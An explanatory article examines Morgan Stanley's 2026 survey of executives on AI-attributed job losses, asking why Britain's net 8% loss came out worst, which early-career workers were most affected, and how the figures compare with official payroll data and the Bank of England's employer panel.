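# Early-career jobs in Morgan Stanley's 2026 survey of AI job losses in Britain

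## What is the Morgan Stanley survey, and whom did it ask?

In January 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that British companies using artificial intelligence (AI) had lost a net 8% of their jobs to it in twelve months, twice the average for the five countries in its survey. The companies had cut or left unfilled about a quarter of their roles because of AI, and new hiring had offset only part of that loss. Bloomberg, which first reported the results in a story that Insurance Journal also carried, said British employers were most likely to cut early-career jobs.

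All of these numbers come from what executives said about their own firms. They cover five industries, and only firms that had already used AI for at least a year. The 8% is therefore not a share of all British jobs, and it can't be converted into one from what the bank has published.

### A survey made for investors

AlphaWise, Morgan Stanley's survey arm, carried out the interviews. The bank launched it in 2008 to provide custom market research to hedge fund managers and other clients, according to Daily Research News Online's *Banks Add 'Alternative' Research (That's Us)* (2008). WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley's AlphaWise Uses Alt Data to Track Coronavirus* lists web research, data visualisation and consumer surveys among AlphaWise's methods.

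Investors want to know which companies will earn more because of AI, and for that question jobs are mainly a cost. Morgan Stanley's public summary, *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), ends with advice on where to look for growth, including staffing and education companies that could profit from retraining. The bank's full research reports also carry a standard warning that it does business with companies it covers and so may have a conflict of interest. The warning appears on the first page of *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of about 3,600 stocks.

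That notice is boilerplate and isn't evidence that anyone distorted the job figures. If anything, the results went against the bank's own view. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025), published the previous September, had argued that AI could increase employment on balance. Stephen Byrd, the bank's head of thematic and sustainability research, said of the new survey that "the magnitude of net job loss surprised us". The investor's point of view did matter in the choice of industries.

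### From the interviews to the headlines

AlphaWise interviewed 935 executives online in October 2025 about the previous twelve months. The figures therefore cover roughly autumn 2024 to autumn 2025, before any of 2026's AI models were released. Morgan Stanley shared the study with Bloomberg, whose story of 26 January 2026 led with Britain. The bank's own article followed on 5 February and mostly gave worldwide averages. Rachel Fletcher, who heads the bank's European sustainability research and co-wrote the report, gave the European detail on 20 February in *AI at Work*, a short podcast (Fletcher, 2026).

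In April 2026 AlphaWise interviewed another 808 senior executives, this time in different industries. The bank's report is dated 11 May. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses Mount* reported the results, including a net loss of 6% for Britain, and called the two rounds "Wave 1" and "Wave 2". Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), a paper about company boards published later, gives the clearest description of both rounds. Journalists covering the survey in January and February did not have that paper, which may explain some of the confusion about who took part.

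### Which firms, in which industries

The October wave included only companies that had used AI for at least a year. Fletcher said most had used it for more than two years, and for that reason she called the result "likely the most significant downside case" for jobs. Byrd used the phrase "worst-case scenario". Companies that have never used AI can't have lost jobs to their own use of it, so including them would probably have shown a smaller loss.

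The sample is less extreme by industry than by length of use, since the April wave found a worldwide net loss of 5%, one percentage point more than the October wave. Early adopters also may not be typical of the firms that will follow them. Some may have bought AI as part of a reorganisation that would have cut jobs anyway.

The October wave covered consumer staples distribution and retail, real estate management and development, transportation, healthcare equipment and services, and automobiles and components. These categories come from the Global Industry Classification Standard, which investors use to sort companies, and they don't always match everyday usage. In their stock lists, Byrd and colleagues put Walmart under consumer staples retail, Uber under transportation, and both the insurer UnitedHealth and the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical under healthcare equipment and services.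 "Retail" here means roughly supermarkets and other sellers of everyday goods. The British clothing chain Next belongs to a different retail category, which the survey did not cover.

Morgan Stanley chose the five industries because its analysts thought them the most likely to feel significant effects from AI soon. The analysts based this judgement on the bank's August 2025 analysis of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The bank estimated how much each industry would gain each year from full adoption of AI and compared that with the industry's forecast earnings for 2026. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year* that the gain exceeded 100% of earnings in consumer staples retail, real estate management and transportation. Healthcare equipment and services, cars and professional services also ranked high.

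This ratio tends to be high for businesses with large payrolls and thin profits, whether or not AI can do an unusually large share of their work. If a supermarket chain earning $40 million a year and a chip designer earning $500 million could each save $50 million a year with AI, the saving would equal 125% of the chain's earnings and 10% of the chip designer's. The measure also included gains from robots. Morgan Stanley projected gains of $920 billion a year for the whole index, including $430 billion from machines such as humanoid robots, and expected the full gains to take many years. Transport ranked high partly because of the expected use of delivery drones and pavement robots.

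This is a reasonable way to pick shares but an odd way to study first jobs, because it left out the employers most people have in mind when they worry about graduates and AI. The October wave did not cover banking, software or professional services (such as consultancies), where many graduates start, although professional services had appeared in the August ranking. AlphaWise surveyed these sectors only in April 2026, together with makers of technology hardware and semiconductors. The January results might therefore include a trainee accountant at a supermarket chain but not one at an accountancy firm.

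### Was Britain among the 935?

Morgan Stanley's February article describes a survey of 935 executives "in the U.S., Germany, Japan and Australia", a list that omits Britain. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"* repeated the four countries but reported British figures in the next paragraph. If the list is complete, the British interviews were either additional to the 935 or came from another source.

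The omission is almost certainly a mistake. Fletcher named five countries in the podcast, including Britain, and according to the later paper on boards, both sets of interviews covered the same five. The averages are also consistent with Britain being included. The simple mean of the five countries' net changes in ITPro's report is a loss of 4.2%, close to the bank's worldwide figure of 4%. Without Britain, the mean would be a loss of about 3.3%. This check assumes that each country counts equally, which Morgan Stanley has not confirmed.

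### What the bank has not published

Morgan Stanley has not released the questionnaire, the number of British respondents or the weighting method. The bank refers anyone who wants a copy of the May report to one of its representatives.

The questionnaire matters because the bank's descriptions of AI's role differ in strength. In the February article, respondents said that AI adoption "had led to" the elimination of 11% of jobs. In Fletcher's podcast, AI "contributed to" it. An executive who closed a department because sales were falling, and who found the decision easier because software could take over some of the work, might agree that AI contributed to the job losses but not that it led to them. It is also unclear what counted as AI, and whether respondents gave exact percentages or ticked a range.

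If the 935 interviews were split evenly over five countries, Britain would have 187, or about 37 for each industry. With 187 answers to a yes-or-no question, the usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. The job figures are averages of percentages, so their margin depends on how much the firms' answers varied, which the bank has not published. A British loss of 8% may well differ from an American gain of 2%, but it is unclear whether it differs from Japan's loss of 7%.

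Weighting could change the result more than either of these. Across all countries, Morgan Stanley found a net gain of 4% in the smallest companies, those with fewer than about 50 staff, and a net loss of 15% in those with 501 to 1,000. If a firm of 25 people adds one job and a firm of 1,000 loses 150, the average loss is 5.5% when each firm counts equally and 14.5% when each job does. The phrase "8% net job losses" could describe either kind of average. Results could also differ between countries because their samples had different mixes of large and small firms, even if similar firms behaved alike.

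### The terms

To *backfill* a role is to hire a replacement for someone who has left. If a payroll clerk resigns and the company shares the work between colleagues and software, the role is not backfilled, and the job disappears without anyone being dismissed.

*Net job loss* combines three counts:

net job loss = (roles eliminated + roles not backfilled − new hires) ÷ jobs

A company with 200 jobs that eliminates 20, leaves 16 empty and hires 24 people has a net loss of 12 jobs, or 6%.

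An *early-career role* is a job for someone in the first years of work, but sources define it differently. The bank's article equates early-career employees with people who have no previous experience. Bloomberg's report in Insurance Journal refers to British jobs that require two to five years of experience. An assistant buyer job that requires three years' experience is therefore early-career by Bloomberg's description but not by the bank's.

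*Entry-level* is a narrower term for jobs that require no earlier experience in the occupation, whether or not they require a degree, so a warehouse picker and a trainee surveyor can both hold one. A *graduate vacancy* is a job that an employer advertises as being for graduates or as requiring a degree, such as a place on a supermarket's graduate management scheme. Many graduates take jobs that aren't advertised this way, such as ordinary sales assistant jobs, so a fall in graduate vacancies is not the same as a fall in the number of graduates hired.

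*AI exposure* is a score for how far the tasks of an occupation or a firm overlap with what AI can do. Morgan Stanley estimated that 37% of tasks in real estate management and development could be automated. On that estimate, an estate agency that has never paid for an AI tool has the same exposure as one that uses AI every day. Stock analysts sometimes use the term differently. Byrd and colleagues use it for a label, such as "enabler", "adopter" or "disrupted", that records how they expect AI to affect a company's business.

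An *attribution* is a respondent's statement that AI caused a change in jobs. For example, a personnel director might say that AI accounts for five of the ten posts the company closed last year. To measure AI's effect, a researcher would have to estimate how many posts the company would have closed without it, perhaps by following similar companies that did not use AI. Every job figure in the Morgan Stanley survey is an attribution, and Fletcher herself said that "disentangling AI from macro forces remains challenging".

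## What does "a quarter of roles cut or left unfilled" mean, and why did Britain come out worst?

The "quarter" in the January headlines is 23%, rounded up. British executives said AI had led their firms to lose that share of their roles in twelve months. They also credited AI with new hires equal to 15% of jobs, which leaves a net loss of 8%.

Redundancies account for only part of the 23%. Across all five countries, Morgan Stanley reported that firms eliminated 11% of jobs and did not backfill another 12%, so slightly more than half of the lost roles disappeared without a dismissal. A firm can also eliminate a post and move its holder to another one. Respondents said 27% of their employees had retrained during the year, though the bank does not say how many of them had held eliminated posts.

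ITPro published the figures for each country. The last column of the table subtracts roles lost from new hires.

| Country | Roles cut or not backfilled | New hires | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |
| Simple mean | 22.4% | 18.2% | −4.2% |

These are very large changes to attribute to one technology in one year. In Germany, the roles lost and the roles added come to 44% of all jobs. If a fifth of a firm's staff leave each year, leaving 12% of jobs unfilled would mean not replacing three in every five leavers, while also hiring new people because of AI. Some supermarkets and car makers may have done this. Or some executives may have reported most of the year's departures and hires, whatever the reason for them. In that case, the 8% would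 be closer to an ordinary change in headcount, partly reflecting falling sales and rising wages.

### Britain's shortfall in hiring

Britain came out worst mainly because its firms hired less. Its net loss was 3.8 points above the five-country mean. Weaker hiring accounts for 3.2 of those points and higher losses for 0.6. British firms had the lowest hiring rate of the five, but the 23% of roles they cut or left unfilled was a point below the figure for Germany, Japan and Australia.

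If British firms had lost the same 23% but hired at the German rate of 20%, their net loss would have been 3%, smaller than Germany's. At the American rate of 19%, it would have been 4%, in line with the worldwide average. This calculation assumes that hiring more would not have changed the number of cuts. Firms that reorganise around AI may close some posts in order to open others, so British firms that hired more might also have cut more.

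Weak hiring explains why Britain did worse than Germany, but less than half of why it did worse than the United States. Britain's net result was ten percentage points below America's, and six of those points came from roles lost. Bloomberg's report in Insurance Journal described British losses as similar to those of other countries, which is true of Germany, Japan and Australia, but American firms lost only 17%. If Britain had lost roles at the American rate, its weak hiring would still have left it with a net loss of 2%.

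Fletcher also attributed the British result mainly to "a lower level of new hires", and added that British firms had left a high level of positions unfilled, though she gave no number. Since the British total was typical, a high figure for unfilled roles implies a low one for eliminated roles. If British firms left 14% of roles unfilled, for example, they would have eliminated only 9%, against 11% across all countries. More of the loss would then have fallen on people looking for work, including those seeking their first job.

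The survey did not test any of the proposed explanations for why British firms hired less. Fletcher mentioned higher labour costs and a weak job market. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, also listed labour costs, along with slow growth and a British workforce concentrated in administrative and professional services roles. The explanation based on the workforce fits the October wave poorly because that wave excluded professional services firms, although other firms, such as supermarket chains, also employ administrators.

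Rebecca Hinds, who heads the Work AI Institute at the software company Glean, told ITPro that British boardrooms seemed especially prone to "cutting first and measuring later". The country figures give this little support, because German, Japanese and Australian companies were cutting slightly more than British ones.

In Fletcher's results by industry, car companies had the largest net job loss in Europe, 13% against 10% worldwide, which she linked to weak sales as well as to AI. But the European figures look poor outside the car industry too. Real estate companies gained a net 1% of jobs worldwide, while in Europe every industry except cars and transport lost about 6% or 7%. Britain and Germany were the only European countries in the survey. If all five countries counted equally, real estate firms in the other three must have added about 6% on average, and weak car sales can't explain that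 difference from Europe.

### Why the bank's total is 4% and not 5%

The worldwide figures of 11% eliminated, 12% not backfilled and 18% hired add up to a net loss of 5%, but Morgan Stanley reported 4%. Rounding can explain the difference. If the unrounded figures were 10.8%, 11.6% and 18.2%, for example, the net loss would be 4.2%, which rounds to 4%. The simple means in the table give the same result.

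A summary of Irina Anghel's Bloomberg story on the news site Ben's Bites puts Australia's net loss at 2%, but ITPro's components give 4%. Rounding is unlikely to explain the difference, so one of the two reports probably contains a mistake. We can't tell which from the worldwide average of 4%, because with Australia at 2% the five-country mean would be 3.8%, which also rounds to 4%.

### Applying 8% to all British jobs

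About 30.3 million people were on British payrolls at the end of 2025, so a loss of 8% would be 2.4 million jobs. Tax records show that the number of employees fell by only 121,000, or 0.4%, between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Workplace Journal's *Payrolled employment down 121,000 annually as unemployment rises to 5.2%* (2026). That period overlaps most of the survey's year, and the scaled-up figure is about 20 times too large. It would still be 13 times too large on the first official estimate for December, a fall of 184,000, which the CBI (2026), an employers' organisation, reported before statisticians revised it.

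The two numbers measure different things, because payrolls also change for reasons besides AI. For Britain to have lost 2.4 million jobs to AI, it would have had to gain 2.3 million for other reasons, which means employment growth of more than 7% in a year apart from AI. There is no sign of such a boom. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) says annual payroll growth fell at a steady rate from 2022 until it turned negative.

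The national fall of 121,000 is 8% of about 1.5 million, or roughly one British employee in 20. If firms like those in the survey employed only that many people, an 8% loss among them would account for the entire national decline. Firms that use AI in some form must employ far more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms were using AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment at their own firm over three years. So either AlphaWise reached an unusual group of AI users, or its respondents blamed AI for many job losses that had other causes.

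The group was unusual by design in its experience with AI and its industries. National payrolls also include schools, hospitals and government offices. The ONS counted 6.21 million people in public sector employment in June 2026, up 33,000 in a year and equal to about a fifth of the payroll total.

The mix of large and small firms could matter just as much. The smallest firms had a net gain of 4%, while firms with 501 to 1,000 staff had a net loss of 15%. If a sample contained only these two groups, with 63% of the firms in the larger group and each firm counted equally, the average would be a loss of 8%. In an economy where the larger firms had a fifth of the jobs and the small ones had the rest, the same behaviour would produce a gain of 0.2%. These shares are invented, and a real economy also has giant employers, for which the bank gave no separate figure. With a different mix, the loss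 could be larger than 8%.

Byrd and Fletcher presented the results as a probable worst case, and other researchers at the bank take a calmer view. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026), published in April, ten weeks after the article on the survey, summarises work by the bank's economists and relies largely on American data. It describes the effect of AI on employment as modest so far, with little evidence of broad job losses. Both accounts can be right, since a small group of early adopters may cut staff without noticeably changing national totals.

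Losses in later years could exceed the worst case for the year to October 2025, because many more firms have adopted AI since then and the systems have improved a great deal. If losses on the scale of the survey had spread to ordinary firms, payrolls should have started to fall much faster, but by the summer of 2026 they had not. The ONS reported a fall of 101,000, or 0.3%, in the year to July 2026, and a provisional fall of 145,000 in the year to August. ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) reported a further monthly drop of 34,000 in the November release. This slow decline began before most firms had bought any AI.

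### Which gaps between countries are large enough to trust?

How far chance could have moved these averages depends on the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one firm's answer and the average. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin for one country = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of firms)

The margin of error for the gap between two countries with equal sample sizes is about 1.4 times (√2) the margin for one country, because chance affects both estimates. The next table assumes the sample was split evenly, with 187 firms in each country, and uses three possible values for the standard deviation.

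| Assumed standard deviation | Margin for one country | Margin for a gap between two | Countries from which Britain clearly differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | ±1.4 | ±2.0 | United States, Germany, Australia |
| 20 points | ±2.9 | ±4.1 | United States |
| 30 points | ±4.3 | ±6.1 | United States |

A standard deviation of ten points is probably too low. A sample split evenly between firms that all gained 4% and firms that all lost 15% would already have a standard deviation of 9.5, and real firms of the same size also differ from one another. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the four-point gap between Britain and Germany falls just short of the margin. So does the gap with Australia, unless Australia's net loss was really 2%.

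The ten-point gap with the United States would hold up with a standard deviation of up to almost 50. The one-point gap with Japan would hold up only if the standard deviation were below 5, which is hardly believable when the averages for small and large firms differ by 19 points. Japan is therefore almost as likely as Britain to belong at the bottom of the list.

All this assumes that the executives are a random sample of the companies in each country, but people who answer an online survey for a market research firm are not a random sample. Surveying more of them would not correct an unrepresentative mix of companies. If the worldwide results by company size are accurate, a British sample with 39 more of the larger firms than the German sample, and 39 fewer of the smallest, would produce a four-point gap even if British and German firms of the same size behaved identically. Industry matters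 less. On the European figures, replacing 39 transport companies with 39 car companies would add about two points to the net loss.

### The second wave

The April 2026 interviews are the best available check on the October results because AlphaWise covered different industries, namely banking, technology and professional services. About half of the twelve months that respondents described were also covered by the first wave. The second-wave results below, reported by Pound Sterling Live, are shown beside those from the first.

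| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles eliminated, all countries | 11% | 12% |
| Roles not backfilled, all countries | 12% | 15% |
| New hires, all countries | 18% | 22% |
| Net change, all countries | −4% | −5% |
| Net change, Britain | −8% | −6% |
| Net change, Germany | −4% | +1% |

Britain again lost more jobs than average, while German firms added jobs. This makes the gap between the two countries considerably more credible. It was four points in October and seven in April, an average of 5.5. With equal numbers of firms in each country and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on that average is about three points. Unrepresentative samples could still produce such a gap, but both surveys would have to be skewed in the same direction.

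The second wave does not confirm that Britain is the worst affected of the five countries. The average loss was 5%, with Britain losing 6% and Germany gaining 1%. If each country counts equally, the United States, Japan and Australia must have lost between 6% and 7% on average, so at least one of them probably did worse than Britain. This is compatible with Morgan Stanley's wording, which is only that Britain "remains among the most impacted" across both waves.

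The published figures also don't show whether weak hiring was again the main reason for the British loss, because Pound Sterling Live did not report losses and hires separately for Britain. Worldwide, the share of lost roles that firms had not refilled rose from 52% to 56%. The bank also said firms were slowing replacement hiring, especially for junior staff.

Britain also did slightly better in this second wave, which is unexpected. The British workforce leans towards banking and professional services, which are among the industries where people most expect AI to replace office work. If that were the main reason for Britain's job losses, the second wave should have shown a larger loss than the first. The two-point difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support this explanation.

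### The same productivity gain, with fewer staff

Greater gains from AI don't explain the British job losses either. Executives in every country reported similar productivity gains from AI. The average was 11.5% worldwide, according to Morgan Stanley, and 10.8% in the United States, according to Fletcher. The bank found the largest gains in Australia and the smallest in Germany.

Reports of the British figure differ. Bloomberg reported an average increase of 11.5%, the same as the worldwide figure, and wrote that almost half of British firms had exceeded it. The IET, Britain's professional body for engineers, wrote that half the firms had gained more than 11.5%, which would make that figure a median rather than an average. The CHRO Association gave about 11% to 12% for all five countries, a range that includes the American 10.8% only after rounding. Fletcher put European firms at 10% to 11%.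 Bloomberg's figure is consistent with hers if German firms gained about 8.5% to 10.5%, so it may well be correct. In the second wave, Britain had the highest gain of the five countries, 10.3% against an average of 9.6%, and the bank's strategists thought faster AI adoption there was a likely reason.

These differences are too small to matter much for jobs. How firms used the gain may matter more. If productivity means output per worker, a British company with a gain of 11.5% and 8% fewer staff would have produced 2.6% more in total. An American company with a gain of 10.8% and 2% more staff would have produced 13% more. Taken literally, these figures mean that American firms used AI to expand, while British firms used it to produce slightly more with fewer people. But growth of 13% in a year is hard to believe for supermarkets and estate agents, so executives were probably giving rough impressions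 of how much AI had helped, perhaps only in the tasks where their staff used it.

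## Which early-career workers were hit most?

Every published account of the survey reports that cuts fell most heavily on people with less than ten years' experience. The accounts disagree about which of those people were hit hardest, and Morgan Stanley has not released the breakdown by experience that would settle the question. Beginners probably fared worst once new hiring is counted, but that is an inference, and the only statement specifically about Britain points to workers with a few years' experience.

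### The conflicting accounts

Morgan Stanley wrote in its February article, which pools all five countries, that firms had cut or left unfilled more jobs for early-career employees, "or those with no previous experience", than for any other group. Employers in Britain told the bank that the early-career jobs they were most likely to cut were those "requiring two to five years of experience", according to Bloomberg's report in Insurance Journal.

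In the trade press, HRD's *AI job cuts hit UK hardest* applied the two-to-five-year finding to every country in the survey. HRreview's *AI leaves UK 'with fewer jobs than it creates' as hiring slows* and Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* both reported a wider group, workers with two to ten years' experience.

| Reported by | Countries | Group with the heaviest cuts |
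|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | All five | No previous experience |
| Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | Britain | Jobs requiring two to five years |
| HRD | All five | Jobs requiring two to five years |
| HRreview and Workplace Insight | Unclear | Two to ten years |

HRD's version is probably a mistake. Its article follows Bloomberg's closely, including a quotation from the head of a mortgage firm in Chelmsford, but HRD seems to have left out the words "in the UK" when rewriting it.

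The claim about workers with two to ten years' experience is harder to dismiss. Both outlets reported that this group was the most likely to lose roles and also the most likely to get retraining, redeployment or a new job. The bank's article mentions retraining and redeployment but not rehiring, and HRreview seems to have published before it, in January, so the two outlets may have worked from a fuller summary of the research. If their finding refers to Britain, it is compatible with Bloomberg's, since two to five years falls within two to ten. If it refers to all five countries, it contradicts the bank's article.

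### Can the bank and Bloomberg both be right?

The British and pooled results can rank the two groups differently if Britain differed from the other countries. With each country counted equally, Britain supplies a fifth of the pooled result. For example, if British firms cut 30% of jobs requiring two to five years' experience and 24% of beginners' jobs, while firms elsewhere cut 22% and 26%, the pooled figures would be 23.6% and 25.6%. Beginners would then have lost a larger share of jobs overall, but a smaller share in Britain.

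The bank's article describes "a consistent pattern across sectors and regions", which might count against this. But the phrase refers to the finding on retraining and may not cover job cuts. A "region" could also be Europe, where German answers would dilute the British ones.

The two accounts may also use different measures. The bank referred to the number of roles lost, while Bloomberg reported which jobs employers were most likely to cut. A different group can be hardest hit on each measure, even within one firm. The supermarket chain in this table is invented, with total losses set at 23% to match the British figure.

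| Experience the job requires | Jobs | Cut or not backfilled | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two years, or none | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Two to five years | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| More than five years | 450 | 70 | 16% |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |

Beginners' jobs account for the largest number of cuts because the chain has so many of them, but jobs requiring two to five years' experience were the most likely to be cut. A newspaper could accurately report either result, and readers would get a different idea of which workers were hit most.

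"Most likely" might also refer to the share of firms that cut jobs in a group, however many they cut. For example, if seven out of ten firms each cut one job for workers with two to five years' experience, and four of the ten each cut five beginners' jobs, more firms would have cut jobs in the experienced group. But 20 beginners' jobs would have been lost, compared with seven in the experienced group.

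The groups may also overlap. The bank's phrase "early-career employees, or those with no previous experience" reads most naturally as defining early-career employees as people with none. But if "or" joins two different groups, the early-career employees could include people with two to five years of experience, and there would be no conflict.

The experience a job requires can also differ from the experience its holder has. Someone who joined a car maker three years ago with no previous experience could belong in either group. A role that a firm has left empty has no current employee to classify, so the executive must have been thinking of the person who left or the person the firm would have hired.

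A difference between countries is the most economical explanation, because it takes both reports at their word. Nothing the bank has published confirms it.

### Who got retraining

The bank's article also reported that workers with two to ten years' experience had the highest rates of retraining and redeployment, but gave no percentages for them. Across all workers, Byrd and colleagues reported that firms retrained the holders of 27% of positions, redeployed 16% and left 15% unchanged. These figures add up to 58%, but the bank puts the share of staff retained at 56%, a gap slightly too large to be explained by rounding.

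The shares, together with those for roles lost, new hires and a small "other" category, add up to 101%, so executives probably put each position into only one category. A job counted as eliminated would then not also be counted as retrained.

HRreview and Workplace Insight reported that one group had both the most cuts and the most retraining, which could be true if few of its jobs stayed the same. Similarly, the largest companies, those with more than 10,000 staff, retrained or redeployed 47% of positions, more than companies of any other size, and still cut or left unfilled 24%. Only 9% of their positions were unchanged.

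High retraining among people with two to ten years' experience doesn't necessarily mean that employers valued them more. A firm can't retrain anyone in a trainee post it has left empty, and an executive might not describe a new recruit's first training as retraining. Some gap between the groups would therefore appear even if firms treated all their existing staff alike. It is also unclear how much training counted, and an afternoon's introduction to a chatbot may have been enough.

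### The second wave: whom firms wanted to hire

The April 2026 interviews moved to banking, technology and professional services, where many more graduates start their careers. According to Pound Sterling Live, employees with less than ten years' experience were the most exposed to having their positions cut or left unfilled. That range includes every group named in the first wave, so it doesn't show which of them was hit most.

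Companies in the survey said candidates with two to ten years' experience would remain the most attractive hires over the next year. Morgan Stanley suggested that firms were prioritising mid-level workers who could supervise AI systems or integrate them into the business, rather than expanding their usual junior ranks.

If firms cut jobs at both levels but then hire mainly at the more experienced level, beginners bear most of the net loss. Suppose the invented supermarket chain also hires 150 people: 40 beginners, 60 people for jobs requiring two to five years' experience and 50 for jobs requiring more. Its net loss is then 8%, the same as the British result in October. The number of jobs requiring two to five years' experience is unchanged, even though they were cut at the highest rate. Beginners' jobs are down by 60, which is three-quarters of the chain's net loss.

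Bloomberg could therefore be right about which jobs British employers were most likely to cut, and early-career workers could still have lost the most. No hiring figures by experience are available for either wave, which weakens this argument. Employers may also struggle to recruit a group they call attractive, particularly if all their competitors want the same people.

### What the 40% for graduates might mean

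Pound Sterling Live also reported that graduate hiring "remains relatively resilient at around 40%", but did not say 40% of what. The figure comes directly after the result on attractive candidates, so it may be the share of companies that named graduates among the people they wanted to hire. It could equally be the share that planned to recruit any graduates.

A third possibility is that graduates made up 40% of new hires, which looks high. New hires in the second wave equalled 22% of jobs, so a company of 1,000 would have recruited about 88 graduates in a year. A fast-growing consultancy might do that, but it is hard to imagine as an average that includes banks and chipmakers. The number would be easier to believe if "graduate" meant anyone with a degree, however long ago they earned it, but it would then have little to do with first jobs.

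The number of graduate jobs can fall even if the share of companies recruiting graduates stays the same. If 40 of every 100 companies recruit graduates two years running, but cut their average intake from ten to six, the share stays at 40% while the number of graduates hired falls from 400 to 240. "Resilient" also implies a comparison with an earlier year or another group of workers, but Pound Sterling Live gave neither, nor a separate figure for Britain.

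So the 40% is weak evidence that graduates were doing well, but it suggests that many employers in these industries had not given up on hiring them.

### No figure for Britain's early-career cuts

The survey does not measure graduate schemes. In the industries covered by the October wave, people with no previous experience would include checkout staff and warehouse pickers as well as management trainees. A supermarket chain employs far more checkout staff and pickers than trainees, so it could lose many beginners' jobs without any change to its graduate scheme.

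The published results don't include the early-career share of British job cuts. In the summary at the top of its article, Morgan Stanley wrote that cuts "affect mostly entry-level employees", which literally means more than half. Further down, the bank reported only that the number of cuts was highest in that group. With three experience groups, the highest share could be as low as 34%. British firms cut or left unfilled 23% of roles, so early-career losses could equal about 8% of all roles if the share was 34%, or about 14% if it was 60%, and the published results are compatible with either.

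Fletcher gave no results by experience level in her podcast. She suggested that higher unemployment among younger workers might be amplifying the British result, but firms hiring fewer beginners could just as well be causing that unemployment.

Research by age doesn't resolve the question. In an April analysis of American data, Morgan Stanley's economists found that unemployment among workers aged 22 to 27 had risen most since 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountants and analysts. The result was weaker when they used the bank's own measures of automation. The age range also covers both disputed groups, since a 22-year-old graduate has usually just started work and a 27-year-old may have five years' experience.

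### Losing the way in, or the next step

Job cuts harm people at different points in their careers. A firm that stops hiring beginners shuts out people looking for their first job, while one that cuts jobs for people with two to five years of experience removes the next step for those who have already started.

Suppose an estate agency hires 20 trainees a year and promotes them after two years. If it halves its intake, ten fewer people a year get to start there. Nobody is dismissed, and the existing trainees may notice little, but two years later the agency has only ten people ready for promotion. If firms across an industry do this, they will run short of the candidates that employers in the second wave said they most wanted.

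If the agency keeps all 20 trainee places but halves the number of posts above them, ten trained people each year must wait for a promotion or leave. They have more experience to offer another employer than a school leaver does, but some will end up applying for junior jobs elsewhere. Beginners then face stronger competition even though no firm has cut trainee posts. HRreview raised the risk of such bottlenecks, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in December 2025 that AI could disrupt the pipeline of talent into senior roles.

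The distinction also affects which statistics could confirm the survey's findings. If employers take on fewer trainees, the number of vacancies for graduates and other beginners should fall. Those figures would not capture the loss of a third-year employee's job, because her employer would not have advertised it as a first job.

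## Do other surveys of employers agree?

Other surveys also find that some British employers are cutting junior jobs because of AI, and that large firms report this far more often than small ones. But they don't support Morgan Stanley's numbers. Its respondents attributed a net loss of 8% of jobs to AI in one year, while executives in the Bank of England's panel put the loss at 0.14% over three years.

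Most of the other surveys count firms instead of jobs, which can make an effect look larger than it is. A retailer that cuts one of its 200 trainee posts counts the same as one that cuts all 200.

### The Bank of England's panel

Yotzov and colleagues ran their four-country survey between November 2025 and January 2026, just after Morgan Stanley's first round. In Britain they used the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly online survey that the Bank of England launched in 2016. They asked how adopting AI had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three years". Executives could choose a rise or fall of more than 5%, a smaller rise or fall, or no impact.

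In Britain, 89% chose "no impact". To average the answers, the researchers counted each large change as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%.

| Country | Yotzov and colleagues, past three years | Morgan Stanley, past year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −0.14% | −8% |
| United States | −0.09% | +2% |
| Germany | +0.07% | −4% |
| Australia | +0.32% | −4% |

Britain comes last in both columns, which gives Morgan Stanley's ranking a little support. But the other three countries are in a different order, and a change of a tenth of a percent over three years is too small for most companies to notice.

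The two surveys are also far apart on productivity. British executives in the panel thought AI had raised sales per employee by less than 0.3% over three years, compared with the 11.5% productivity gain that Bloomberg reported from Morgan Stanley's survey. Since the bank's respondents reported much larger effects on both jobs and productivity, any explanation that applies only to jobs is probably incomplete.

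### Why the results are so far apart

The different time periods don't explain why the two surveys disagree. The panel's question covered three years, including nearly all of the year that Morgan Stanley asked about. Unless AI had added jobs in the other two years, the panel should have shown the larger loss.

Morgan Stanley interviewed only firms that had used AI for at least a year, but this explains less of the difference between its results and the panel's than it might seem to. In the panel, 71% of British firms used some form of AI, and 61% had already done so in early 2025. Even if that 61% accounted for the panel's entire job loss, their average loss would be only about 0.2%.

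But in the panel, "use" can mean a marketing assistant drafting text with a chatbot, and AlphaWise may have found firms that relied on AI much more heavily. If firms like those in the Morgan Stanley survey lost 8% of their jobs and AI had no net effect anywhere else, those firms would account for only about 2% of the jobs that the panel represents. It would be surprising if AlphaWise's sample were made up almost entirely of such firms, because the main condition for taking part was a year's use of AI.

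The choice of industries doesn't explain the difference either. Transport, which Morgan Stanley covered, was among the worst-affected British sectors in the panel, and its loss was 0.4%.

The answer bands could understate some large cuts, since a firm that lost 30% of its staff would count as having lost 7.5%. But they can't understate cuts by enough to bring the national average to 8%. Only firms with about 11% of the jobs reported any effect, and they would have needed to lose 73% of their staff to produce that average.

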